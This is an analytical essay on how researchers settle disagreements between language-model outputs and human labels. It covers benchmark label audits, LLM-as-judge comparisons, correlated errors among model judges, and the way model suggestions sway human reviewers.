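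*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a study of 100 trials, has an adjudicator check disputed answers against the trial report without knowing their source. One team of two people will extract the data by hand. In the other team, one person will prompt the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a second will check its output and remove wording that would reveal the model's involvement, such as an explanation of why it supplied a median instead of a mean. Where the two teams differ, the adjudicator, a senior colleague, can find both wrong and will grade each error as inconsequential, minor or major.

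Nobody will check the data on which the teams agree, so any mistake that both make will stay hidden. Both could easily make the same mistake if, say, a trial's abstract and its results table give different numbers and both teams copy the abstract.

### Matching a view and finding a fact

The colleague who reads the trial report has a different kind of authority from Enron's Topic Authorities. If she writes that a trial had 212 patients and the report gives 221, anyone who opens the report can correct her. Whether a mailbox warning is relevant depends only on the Topic Authority's own judgement, so scoring a rater against that person measures only whether the two agree.

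Raters can learn to match one person's view of what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite a study by Ellen Voorhees in which pairs of expert assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either had marked relevant. She inferred that no search system could do much better than 65% recall at 65% precision. Waterloo and H5 averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, in part because they could ask the Topic Authority what counted as relevant. Clients need legal assistants to follow the senior lawyer's view, since that lawyer answers to the court. But the scores measure how well the teams followed one lawyer's instructions, and they could have been lower under another lawyer's rulings even if the teams had done the same work.

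Researchers therefore have to check the two kinds of adjudicator differently. When the adjudicator looks up answers in a text, a second person can look up a sample of the same answers, and any difference means one of them made a mistake. When the adjudicator defines the answer, a second adjudicator who disagrees may be equally right, so the useful test is to rescore the raters under the second adjudicator's definition and see what changes.

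*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a test of this kind on a 2019 TREC collection. Two new annotators judged the documents for every topic. They often disagreed, but the ranking of the search systems stayed stable. The ranking of the human teams in the Verizon data was also stable. The first team had higher precision and F1 under both standards, and the second had higher recall, although both teams' F1 scores fell by more than half. One adjudicator's definition of relevance may therefore be enough to rank raters who had equal access to that adjudicator, but the scores themselves depend on the definition. If only one rater could consult the adjudicator, or learned from the adjudicator's rulings as one of the Verizon systems did, even the ranking is in doubt.

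Many disputes need both kinds of ruling. Most of the emails that reviewers missed in the TREC data were relevant however the request was interpreted, so the Topic Authority was in effect looking up the answer. The eligibility of a medical study can depend on a fact, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random, or on what the review authors count as usual care. If adjudicators record which kind of ruling they made each time, the factual errors can be counted separately, as Grossman and Cormack did with their 137 plain mistakes and 67 departures from the guidelines.

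## Text benchmarks: experts re-label what language models dispute

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of test items, each with a label that counts as the correct answer. People wrote most of these labels, often quickly and cheaply, and researchers use them for years. Some are wrong, as were many of the first-round labels in the Enron searches.

Researchers look for wrong labels in a benchmark with an annotation audit. Models label the items again, and experts re-label only those where the models assign a different label with high confidence. The researchers then correct the benchmark and score the models again. Laboratories did the same with chlamydia tests, but without the confidence filter.

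This practice predates chatbots. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) had people check items that models had flagged in widely used test sets. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which re-labels a collection of texts marked with word meanings, describes two audits from 2020. One audit examined a dataset about relations between people and organisations and included a control sample. The other examined a dataset of names in news stories and found about as many errors in the test labels as the best models made.

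### Four datasets and 84 overturned labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, audited four datasets of text pairs labeled for whether one text is factually consistent with the other. In one pair, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text to be checked is "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset's label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts agreed with the models.

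The researchers gave 160 items from each dataset to two models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, with four differently worded prompts each. They averaged the eight resulting probabilities, then used the answer with the higher average as the "ensemble" prediction and that average as its confidence.

Two of the authors then re-labelled every test item on which the ensemble and the stored label differed, whatever the confidence. They worked separately, in shuffled order, and saw neither label. Their kappa was 0.49 at first and 0.85 after they had discussed their differences. The published percentages imply these counts:

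| Dataset | Disputed, of 160 | Labels overturned | Overturned, as a share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 63 | 27 (16.9% of items) | 43% |
| Dialogue | 55 | 34 (21.2%) | 62% |
| Fact verification | 28 | 13 (8.1%) | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 36 | 10 (6.2%) | 28% |
| Total | 182 | 84 (13.1%) | 46% |

(The experts' kappa covers 222 items, so they must have labelled some others too.)

Labels were more likely to be wrong when the ensemble disputed them confidently. The experts overturned more than two-thirds of the labels it disputed with over 95% confidence, so they must have kept most of those it disputed less confidently. For test sets, a 95% threshold would have saved more than half of the experts' work but missed roughly two-fifths of the errors they found. Nahum and colleagues used thresholds mainly for training data, because there is too much of it for experts to check. They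 removed or reversed the labels that the ensemble confidently rejected, and a smaller model trained on the resulting data improved by up to 4%.

Correcting the test labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%, PaLM2's from 71% to 81% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 83%. The paper's claim that models may perform up to 15% better is based on the relative increase in the area under the curve, which rose from 0.81 to 0.93 for GPT-4.

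### How much of the rise the design guarantees

The ensemble matched the stored label on 458 of the 640 items, or 71.6%. Nahum and colleagues counted all 458 as correct without checking them, so the ensemble's score could only rise, as in discrepant analysis. Overturning 84 of the other 182 labels raised it to 542, or 84.7%. Deciding those 182 by coin toss would have raised it to about 85.8%, so the 13-point rise is not evidence that the models are good.

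The experts sided with the stored label 98 times and with the ensemble 84 times. If the experts were right, the stored labels were about 2 points more accurate than the ensemble, a gap that could be due to chance. The models were probably better than reported, but the rulings are no evidence that they were better than the people who wrote the labels.

The ensemble was probably better than reported, because its original accuracy of 71.6% would be right only if it and the stored label had made the same mistake on 84 of the 458 unchecked items (18%). *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests a much lower rate. It used a statistical method from exam design to flag suspicious items, and found that 81% of them were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items it checked. If 3% of Nahum and colleagues' 458 agreements were joint errors, the ensemble's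 accuracy would be about 82.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the two audits used different benchmarks and flagging methods.

Even a 3% error rate among unflagged items can leave many bad labels, because most items are never flagged. If an audit flagged 5% of a benchmark and had these two error rates, about 40% of the bad labels would be among the unflagged items.

The guarantee applies only to the ensemble. Any other model gains a correct answer when the experts overturn a label it had rejected, and loses one when it had agreed with that label. GPT-4's rise of 10 percentage points implies that it agreed with the ensemble on about 74 of the 84 overturned labels. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the datasets' own labels, fell from 76% to 73%, which implies that it agreed with the ensemble on only about 32. It dropped from second to eighth of nine models when ranked by area under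 the curve.

Nahum and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa had learned the mistakes in its training labels, which fits the results. But the study design also put DeBERTa at a disadvantage. If it rejected a bad label that the ensemble accepted, no expert reviewed the item and DeBERTa was marked wrong. It could gain points only for errors that GPT-4 and PaLM2 had found. A fairer ranking would need experts to re-label the items that any of the nine models disputed.

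Nahum and colleagues also compared models with people on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowd workers. Because the experts had rated every summary, the choice of which ones they reviewed could not favour the models. Averaged over four aspects of quality, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.04 for the crowd workers'. This is good evidence that the models rated the summaries better than those crowd workers did.

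Some audits use methods that favor the models even more. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two adjudicators re-judge summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the stored label did not all agree. They too counted every unanimous case as correct, and reported that accuracy on one dataset rose by 4 points for GPT and 9 for Gemini. The adjudicators could read the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. If the adjudicators could not settle a case, the researchers took a majority vote among the stored label, the two models and the two adjudicators. When the adjudicators split, two models that agreed against the stored label would therefore always win three votes to two.

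### Arguments about the minimum wage and abortion

The same procedure can also leave most disputes as model errors. Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, gave models sentences from online debates and asked whether each was an argument for a position, an argument against it or no argument. Crowd workers had written the stored labels. For 200 sentences about the minimum wage, the researchers reviewed all 46 on which GPT-4o or o3-mini, another OpenAI model, had disagreed with the label:

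| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes with the stored label | 31 | 35 |
| Model right | 13 | 10 |
| Label right | 17 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |

GPT-4o did better partly because it more often answered "no argument". Many sentences that look like arguments don't reveal which side the writer is on once they are taken out of the discussion.

Counting the rulings for the models as correct answers would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91% and o3-mini's from 82.5% to 87.5%. Pietroń and colleagues call this conclusion "premature" because they had not checked the 154 sentences on which the models and the annotators agreed. They suspect that shared mistakes are rare there, since those sentences are probably easier, but say they can't give a definite number based on a suspicion. Their caution is justified, because if 13 of the 154 sentences (8%) had a wrong label that GPT-4o repeated,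 its accuracy would be back at 84.5%. Such errors wouldn't change the 3.5-point gap between the two models' corrected accuracies, since both gave the same answers on those sentences.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and sentences about abortion. One annotator re-labelled all 442 sentences for which GPT-5.2's label differed from the stored one and marked those that a reasonable person could classify in more than one way.

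| | Sentences | Annotator sided with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 205 | 83 (40%) |
| Not borderline | 237 | 4 (2%) |
| Total | 442 | 87 (20%) |

The other 355 disputes, or 80%, remained model errors. Of the 87 rulings for the model, 83 concerned borderline sentences, where a new label from one person is a second opinion rather than a correction. Only the other four, all on clear-cut sentences, were plain mistakes in the stored labels. The follow-up, described as a pilot, did not check the labels the model agreed with, and it concludes only that the reported scores may not fully reflect the model's performance.

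The share of disputes that experts decided in the models' favor ranges from 62% for the dialogue dataset to 20% here. This share depends on the quality of the stored labels as well as on the model, so the figure from one benchmark cannot be applied to another.

### Two judges, one blind annotator and twenty controls

Many researchers now use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much accuracy researchers lose by using a cheap judge. It compares JEV, a service from the company TypeSafe that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgement.

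The researchers took 990 items from three benchmarks. In RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two answers. JudgeBench sets the same task with harder questions that mostly have a correct answer, such as those in mathematics and code. In HaluEval, a judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Exactly one of the two judges matched the benchmark's label on 108 of the 990 items, and neither did on 55. A member of the research team re-judged all 163, mixed with 20 control cases on which both judges had matched the label.

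The annotator saw no labels, verdicts or groupings, and the researchers shuffled the order of the paired answers. The annotator could use calculators and run code, and could rule that both answers were acceptable, that neither was, or that the case could not be decided. The researchers had fixed this protocol in advance.

| | RewardBench (400 items) | JudgeBench (350) | HaluEval (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
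| Judges disagreed | 29 | 69 | 10 |
| Ruled for JEV / GPT-6 / undecided | 5 / 17 / 7 | 1 / 57 / 11 | 2 / 8 / 0 |
| GPT-6's lead, stored labels | 1.3 points | 14.6 points | −0.8 points |
| GPT-6's lead, human rulings | 3.0 points | 16.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% interval | 0.8 to 5.3 | 12.3 to 20.0 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| Corrected accuracy, JEV / GPT-6 | 93.0% / 95.2% | 78.6% / 93.7% | 95.8% / 98.3% |

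GPT-6's lead is the more secure result because it doesn't depend on the unchecked items. It is clearest on JudgeBench, where the rulings favored GPT-6 by 27 to 0 on reasoning, 9 to 0 on code and 7 to 0 on mathematics. A modest bias in the annotator could not produce such one-sided results.

The corrected accuracies depend on the other 827 items, where both judges had matched the label. The annotator checked 20 of these as controls, confirmed the label on 18, and could not decide on the other two. With only 20 controls, though, up to about 14% of the 827 labels could still be wrong.

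HaluEval had many wrong labels. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 items, and the annotator agreed with the judges on 24 of them, usually because the evidence supported an answer labelled as hallucinated. Correcting only those 24 labels raised each judge's score by 10 points.

Using two judges also catches some of the errors that one judge shares with the labels. On HaluEval, when JEV matched the label but GPT-6 did not, the annotator still checked the item. Of the 10 items on which the judges disagreed, the stored labels favoured JEV on 6 and the annotator favoured it on only 2, so JEV lost credit for at least 4 items where it had matched a wrong label. If the annotator had checked only the items where JEV disagreed with the label, JEV's corrected accuracy would have been at least 97.5% instead of 95.8%.

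The weakest part of the design is the second opinion. The protocol called for a second person, but the researchers used a model, Claude Fable 5.1. One author, who had already seen the overall results, then decided the 39 items on which the model and the annotator disagreed. If the model and the annotator made the same mistake, it went uncorrected. Twenty-one of the 39 were among the 50 re-judged RewardBench items, so the 3-point lead there, a net 12 rulings, depends heavily on one author's decisions. The published intervals account for sampling error but not for such errors of judgement.

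### GPT-5.5 rules on disputed proofs

Re-judging takes people's time, so some researchers give the job to a stronger model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested three cheap models as graders of proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts had graded 1,000 proofs from 0 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Grayzel passed a proof only if all three models passed it, and this rule matched the experts' verdict on 879 proofs.

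Grayzel drew 40 of the 121 disputes at random, 25 in which only the models had passed the proof and 15 in which only the experts had. He gave them to GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, with the same instructions but not the earlier grades.

| | Disputes | GPT-5.5 sided with the cheap judges | With the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the models passed the proof | 25 | 10 (40%) | 15 |
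| Only the experts passed the proof | 15 | 8 (53%) | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 18 (45%) | 22 |

With 40 cases, the 95% interval for the judges' 45% share runs from about 31% to 60%. The sample also underrepresents proofs that only the experts passed, which made up 76 of the 121 disputes. Weighting for this raises the judges' share to about 48%. If the rulings are correct, the cheap judges were about as accurate as the experts.

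Grayzel reads the 45% only as a sign that most disputes are not clear-cut mistakes by the judges, and adds that a model's disagreement with a human grade does not by itself make that grade doubtful. In its explanations, GPT-5.5 usually accepted the outline of a proof, and its verdict depended on one technical decision, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Human graders have to make the same decision, and a stronger mathematician has no special authority over it.

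Some of the disputes came from the grading scale, because the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A model that saw a mostly correct proof with a gap had to choose between a 1 and a pass. In 32 of the 45 cases where only the models passed the proof, the expert had given it 4 or 5. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts that such a proof should fail, it gave the proof 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the expert's grade.

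### When a stronger model is independent

A model is a useful adjudicator if its mistakes differ from those of the models it rules on, but models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is larger for models that share a developer or architecture, and for more accurate models. Choosing a stronger adjudicator can therefore increase this overlap.

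Researchers express the overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten are worth about 3.5. For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine contradicted the stored label on 5.1% of items, while independent judges would almost never have done so. Just over half of those answers wrongly reported a contradiction between two texts. A tenth model with the same habit would confirm the other nine.

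Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models, including each company's more expensive ones, repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, even though JEV works differently.

These studies count an answer as an error when it contradicts the reference label, so some of the overlapping errors may be cases where the models are right and the label is wrong. Li and colleagues found this on HaluEval, where a blind human annotator agreed with both judges against 24 of 26 labels. On JudgeBench, both judges contradicted the label on 15 items, and the same annotator agreed with the judges on 1, agreed with the label on 4, and was undecided on 10. Adding more models to the panel cannot show whether the models or the labels are right, because the models agree with each other in either case.

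In the earlier formula for adjudicators' mistakes, errors that the adjudicator shares with the judges lower h, the chance that it recognises a correct human. GPT-5.5 sided with the cheap judges in 45% of the disputes. If it ruled correctly 80% of the time whichever side was right, the judges were right in about 42% of the disputes. If it recognised a correct judge 95% of the time but a correct expert only 60% of the time, because it made some of the same mistakes as the judges, they were right in only about 9%. Blinding doesn't prevent shared errors. GPT-5.5 had no access to the earlier grades, but it comes from the same developer as one of the three judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and it had the same instructions as all of them.

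Models can also share errors with human raters. In the audit that used exam statistics, one reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training) agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. This could mean that its developers had trained it on the benchmark, including the wrong labels. If used as an adjudicator, it would tend to uphold such labels. Nahum and colleagues similarly note that their ensemble would have found fewer errors if its models had memorised the datasets.

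A stronger model is easier to trust as an adjudicator when it can work out the answer and someone can check the work. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits a benchmark of medical calculations, using a process that relies on models to produce reference labels for 887 items. Physicians calculated the answers for only 50 of the items, but anyone can repeat a calculation. By contrast, convention determines whether a proof may leave out a step or which of two friendly answers is better, and an adjudicator from the same model family as the judges may have learned the same convention.

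Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. The same test works for an adjudicator model if the examples are disputes that people have already settled carefully. Li and colleagues' second pass comes close to this. Before the author stepped in, Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with the human annotator on 93% of the HaluEval items, 84% of those from JudgeBench and 58% of those from RewardBench (kappa 0.81, 0.74 and 0.29). On this evidence, a model could have replaced the annotator for checking answers against supplied evidence with little change in the rulings, but not for deciding which of two answers people would prefer. Li and colleagues warn that even high agreement doesn't prove that the model is independent of the judges, since it may fail where they do.

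## Chatbot answers: reviewers swayed by the model, and reviewers who disagree

Li and colleagues' annotator re-judged disputed benchmark items, mixed with control cases, without seeing any labels. Showing reviewers the model's answer and asking them to correct it takes less work, but their judgments are then no longer independent and can shift towards the model's.

### Labels from people who saw the model's suggestions

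Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this drift in a pre-registered experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They paid 350 online annotators to make 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston. The 200 New York excerpts came from conversations about health and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and annotators chose which of 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

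Some annotators worked without help. Others saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen, either as a list of suggested tags, as a list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the answer form. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's themes. With them, it chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format, so naming the AI as the source did little to put people off. The researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and then scored each model against the labels:

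| Labels treated as the truth | GPT-4's F1 | Llama's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| From people who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From people who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Both models' scores rose by about a third of a point, though their answers had not changed. The annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their work but no faster. They also agreed with each other more. All five annotators endorsed 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, and 38% when the form highlighted the themes in advance. This agreement came from showing everyone the same suggestions, so it is less reassuring than high agreement among reviewers normally is.

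The labels also changed what a researcher would conclude about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues chose a task with several plausible answers and used crowd workers, who may be easier to sway than experts. A 2024 TREC track used trained judges instead. Forty-five systems answered questions and cited web passages for their sentences, and the judges decided whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the judges' labels with GPT-4o's. On 22 questions the judges worked from scratch, and on 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

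| Human and GPT-4o labels | From scratch (6,742 pairs) | Editing GPT-4o's label (4,165 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One step apart | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| "Full" against "none" | 7.4% | 7.6% |

The two columns cover different questions, which may explain part of the gap, though GPT-4o used its three labels in similar proportions on both sets. The judges who saw GPT-4o's label disagreed with it by one step far less often but contradicted it outright just as often. They seem to have overruled its plain mistakes and gone along with it in doubtful cases.

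Other people may also miss plain mistakes. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Asking people to judge before seeing the assessment removes this anchoring, but they then have to apply a complicated standard without help, and they tend to change their criteria as they go.

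### An independent judge who agreed with GPT-4o

Thakur and colleagues also drew about 15 disputes at random from each question, 537 in all. One independent person judged them again from scratch:

| Independent judge matched | From-scratch questions | Editing questions |
|---|---|---|
| The first human judge | 31% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Someone choosing among three labels at random would match each side in a third of the disputes, so on the from-scratch questions the independent judge agreed with the first judge no more often than chance. The disputes made up 44% of the from-scratch pairs, so if the independent judge was right, GPT-4o's 20-point lead on the disputes would put it about 9 points ahead on all the from-scratch pairs.

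This is good evidence against treating the first judges' labels as the truth, but it comes from one person, whose kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.29. The conference version, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), calls this person an expert. The independent judge was more generous than the first judges, finding full support in half of the disputed pairs, while the first judges had found no support in 47%. GPT-4o was generous too, and a shared lower threshold could explain part of their agreement but not all of it, because kappa allows for how often each rater uses each label, and the independent judge's kappa with the first judges was −0.03. Nobody re-judged the pairs on which GPT-4o and the first judges had agreed, so the study gives no corrected accuracy for either.

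Some of the first judges' errors were oversights. One judge marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Judges also sometimes marked "full support" for a claim that was not in the passage, perhaps because they knew it from elsewhere. GPT-4o overlooked the ends of sentences and confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists.

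Other disputes are less clear. One sentence said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage described only one partner who had. Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake, but a strict reader could defend that label.

### Keep, switch or call it subjective

Researchers can ask the original rater to reconsider instead of bringing in a new judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, did this with five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. The experts read long reports that AI research tools had written to answer scientific questions, and flagged passages that did not address the question. A Gemini model did the same. In one round, the experts picked existing questions within or near their field. In the other, they wrote questions about their own research, which they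 knew much better.

The researchers then took ten questions from each round, choosing those where the experts' and the model's scores differed most. They highlighted 151 disagreements about relevance and showed the expert the model's reason where it had given one. The expert could keep the original answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

Experts kept their answer in 15% to 17% of cases in both rounds. They switched to the model's answer more often on questions they had not written, and were more likely to call the difference subjective on questions about their own research. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test assumes that the 151 choices were independent. They came from five people reading 20 reports, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

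The third option, "subjective", is important because with only "keep" and "switch", the experts would have had to count every subjective case as a mistake by one side. But an expert can also choose "subjective" to avoid admitting a mistake or arguing with the model. A second expert could help distinguish these cases, since passages that both experts independently call subjective are probably ambiguous.

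### Persuasion or learning

Hwang and colleagues suggest that people with less specific expertise switched more because the model's reasons explained details they had not known. But people who know less are also worse at spotting a bad argument, so they may have switched because they were misled. Both explanations predict more switching on less familiar questions, so we can't tell from this result which is correct.

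The number of switches can't decide it either. Suppose reviewers see 100 disputes in which the model is right 60 times and wrong 40 times:

| | Switch when the model is right | Switch when it is wrong | Total switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who weigh the reasons | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60 |
| Reviewers who defer to the model | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 |

Both groups switch 60 times. Only the first group's rulings are evidence of who was right, because the second group is as likely to accept a bad reason as a good one.

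To tell these groups apart, researchers have to show reviewers some wrong answers. They could take passages that a careful blind panel has already settled, have a model write equally fluent reasons for the correct label and for a wrong one, and show one at random. Reviewers who are learning would accept the correct suggestions much more often than the wrong ones. They should also do better afterwards on new passages without suggestions, unlike those who were merely persuaded.

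Even when nobody knows the right answers, researchers can test whether people copy a model's suggestions by showing different people suggestions from different models. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, some people saw GPT-4's themes and others saw Llama's for the same excerpts. If people mainly copied, each group's labels should match the suggestions it saw, but if the suggestions mainly reminded people of themes they had overlooked, the two groups' labels should be similar even where the models differed.

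We can't tell from the published scores whether the two assisted groups converged on the same labels or each copied the model it saw. GPT-4's and Llama's themes matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, which is roughly what we would expect if both matched a common truth at 0.79 and made unrelated mistakes (0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62). Comparing the two groups' labels directly would show which happened.

### Medical answers judged by three groups

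Reviewers can also disagree when no model has influenced them. Cecil and Freedman asked medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers to look for factual errors in 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. GPT-5 then searched the same text. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because these human annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. General practitioners ruled on each section from their own knowledge, while online workers who had passed a fact-checking test looked for published evidence.

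| Who judged | Share of the 834 sections marked as containing an error |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 71% |
| Fact checkers | 75% |
| Medical experts | 84% |

The annotators' figure is low partly by design, since 389 of the sections were included only because GPT-5 had flagged something the annotators had missed. But adjudicators usually upheld those flags. Judged by either group's rulings, a single annotator had found only about a fifth of the errors.

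The adjudicators often disagreed too. Two medical experts each judged 114 of the sections. They agreed on 92 (81%), but alpha was only 0.05, because they said "error" 89% of the time and two people who did that at random would agree on about 80% of sections. At least one expert found no error in 24 sections, but both found none in only 2. Pairs of fact checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of 0.15.

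The groups' instructions explain some of the differences between them. The researchers told annotators that they did not have to check references, but told medical experts that a citation to a non-existent publication was a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that the experts ruled wrong received a comment about citations.

The instructions may also have inflated the number of errors the medical experts reported. Experts first judged each section without help, and called 65% of them wrong. Those who had found no error, or who said they needed to do research, then read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and were asked to judge the section again "assuming the comments are correct". This raised the share judged wrong to 85%, so nearly a quarter of the experts' error rulings depended on comments they had not verified.

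The fact checkers' judgements give some idea of how often that assumption fails. They said they needed research for 35% of their judgements, and in roughly a quarter of those the evidence they found supported the chatbot. When medical experts needed research, all but two of the sections were judged to be errors.

Cecil and Freedman also measured how much GPT-5 gained from helping to choose the sections. Its original output had 90% precision and 71% recall against the experts' rulings. A second run with the same prompt had about 82% precision and 67% recall against the same rulings. Some of the new flags may have been correct but counted as false alarms because no adjudicator had reviewed them, a disadvantage DeBERTa also had in Nahum and colleagues' audit.

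In a smaller test, medical experts reviewed 124 sections of an earlier dataset, MedExpert, on which GPT-5 and the published labels differed. They upheld 51 of the 65 errors reported only by GPT-5 and rejected 27 of the 59 marked only in the labels, so they sided with GPT-5 in 78 of the 124 cases. However, they used a broader definition of an error than MedExpert's annotators had, and some of the errors they upheld seemed unlikely to cause harm, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a prenatal test.

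### Whether disagreement is worth keeping

Researchers usually want one label per case, so they treat disagreement as a defect. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that this suits only some questions. Anyone who counts how often a name occurs in a document should get the same number, so a different answer is a mistake. But people judging whether a remark is sexist or political have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. For such questions, Kraus and Kroll argue, the spread of answers is the finding, and a majority vote discards it. For example, a company building a filter for offensive language needs to know if a third of its users would object to a remark.

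Stricter rules can produce agreement without making the labels better. Kraus and Kroll describe a study that classified television programmes by violence using detailed definitions. The coders agreed well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Hwang and colleagues found signs of stable differences among their experts, who agreed on which of two reports was better only 55% of the time. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether sources backed up the claims, a pattern that is hard to explain by carelessness. But agreement rose to 73% when the researchers compared only a strong system with a weak one, so some of the disagreement came from choices between reports of nearly equal quality.

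The reply is that much disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear questions, so preserving it preserves mistakes. The judge who missed Joe Jonas's age, for example, made a mistake. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) offers the best evidence about unclear questions. HealthBench is a set of health conversations in which doctors grade a chatbot's answers, and a separate panel of doctors had sorted the conversations by what was uncertain about them. The grading doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was vague, but in only 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

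This supports the reply, since better-written questions could remove about half of the disagreement on the vague cases. It doesn't explain the remaining 13%, which is just as high when the question is clear. It also doesn't show that doctors agree about unsettled medicine, because they may only agree on how a chatbot should answer such a question, for instance by admitting the uncertainty.

Kraus and Kroll accept that every labelling task includes some careless errors. They recommend using clear instructions, practice rounds and a small pilot study to remove these errors before interpreting the remaining disagreement. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much disagreement remains, and this will differ between a question about a drug's dose and a question about the quality of a report.

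### Judging twice, and allowing "undecidable"

Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design can't separate slips, such as a wrong click, from true disagreement. To tell them apart, they would need reviewers to judge some of the same cases again weeks later, without seeing their first answers. Reviewers who contradict themselves are making slips, while those who repeat their own answers but differ from each other truly disagree.

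For yes/no questions, this comparison gives an estimate. Let w be how often a reviewer repeats their own answer, b how often two reviewers agree, and d the share of cases on which their settled views differ. When two reviewers hold the same view, they agree as often as one reviewer agrees with themselves, which is w. When their views differ, they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 1 − w. So

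b = (1 − d)w + d(1 − w), which rearranges to d = (w − b) / (2w − 1).

The fact checkers agreed on 67.5% of sections. What that means depends on how consistent they were individually, which nobody measured:

| A fact checker repeats their own answer | Settled views differ on |
|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 31% of sections |
| 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 70% | 6% |

At 70%, nearly all the disagreement would come from carelessness, and more attentive reviewers would fix it. At 95%, most of it would be real difference of opinion, and a third fact checker with a casting vote would only add another opinion. The formula assumes that slips are unrelated and that all reviewers are equally careful. If reviewers all tend to overlook the same subtle error, they will give the same wrong answer each time and agree with each other.

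Two reviewers may read a vague instruction differently, so a stable difference between them doesn't always mean the case is ambiguous. The next step is to clarify the rule or supply the missing facts, then ask again. The TREC judges, for example, could have a rule for whether a passage about one partner supports a claim about "some partners". If the reviewers then agree, the disagreement came from the unclear rule or the missing facts. If they still differ, the case is ambiguous in the sense that matters for adjudication.

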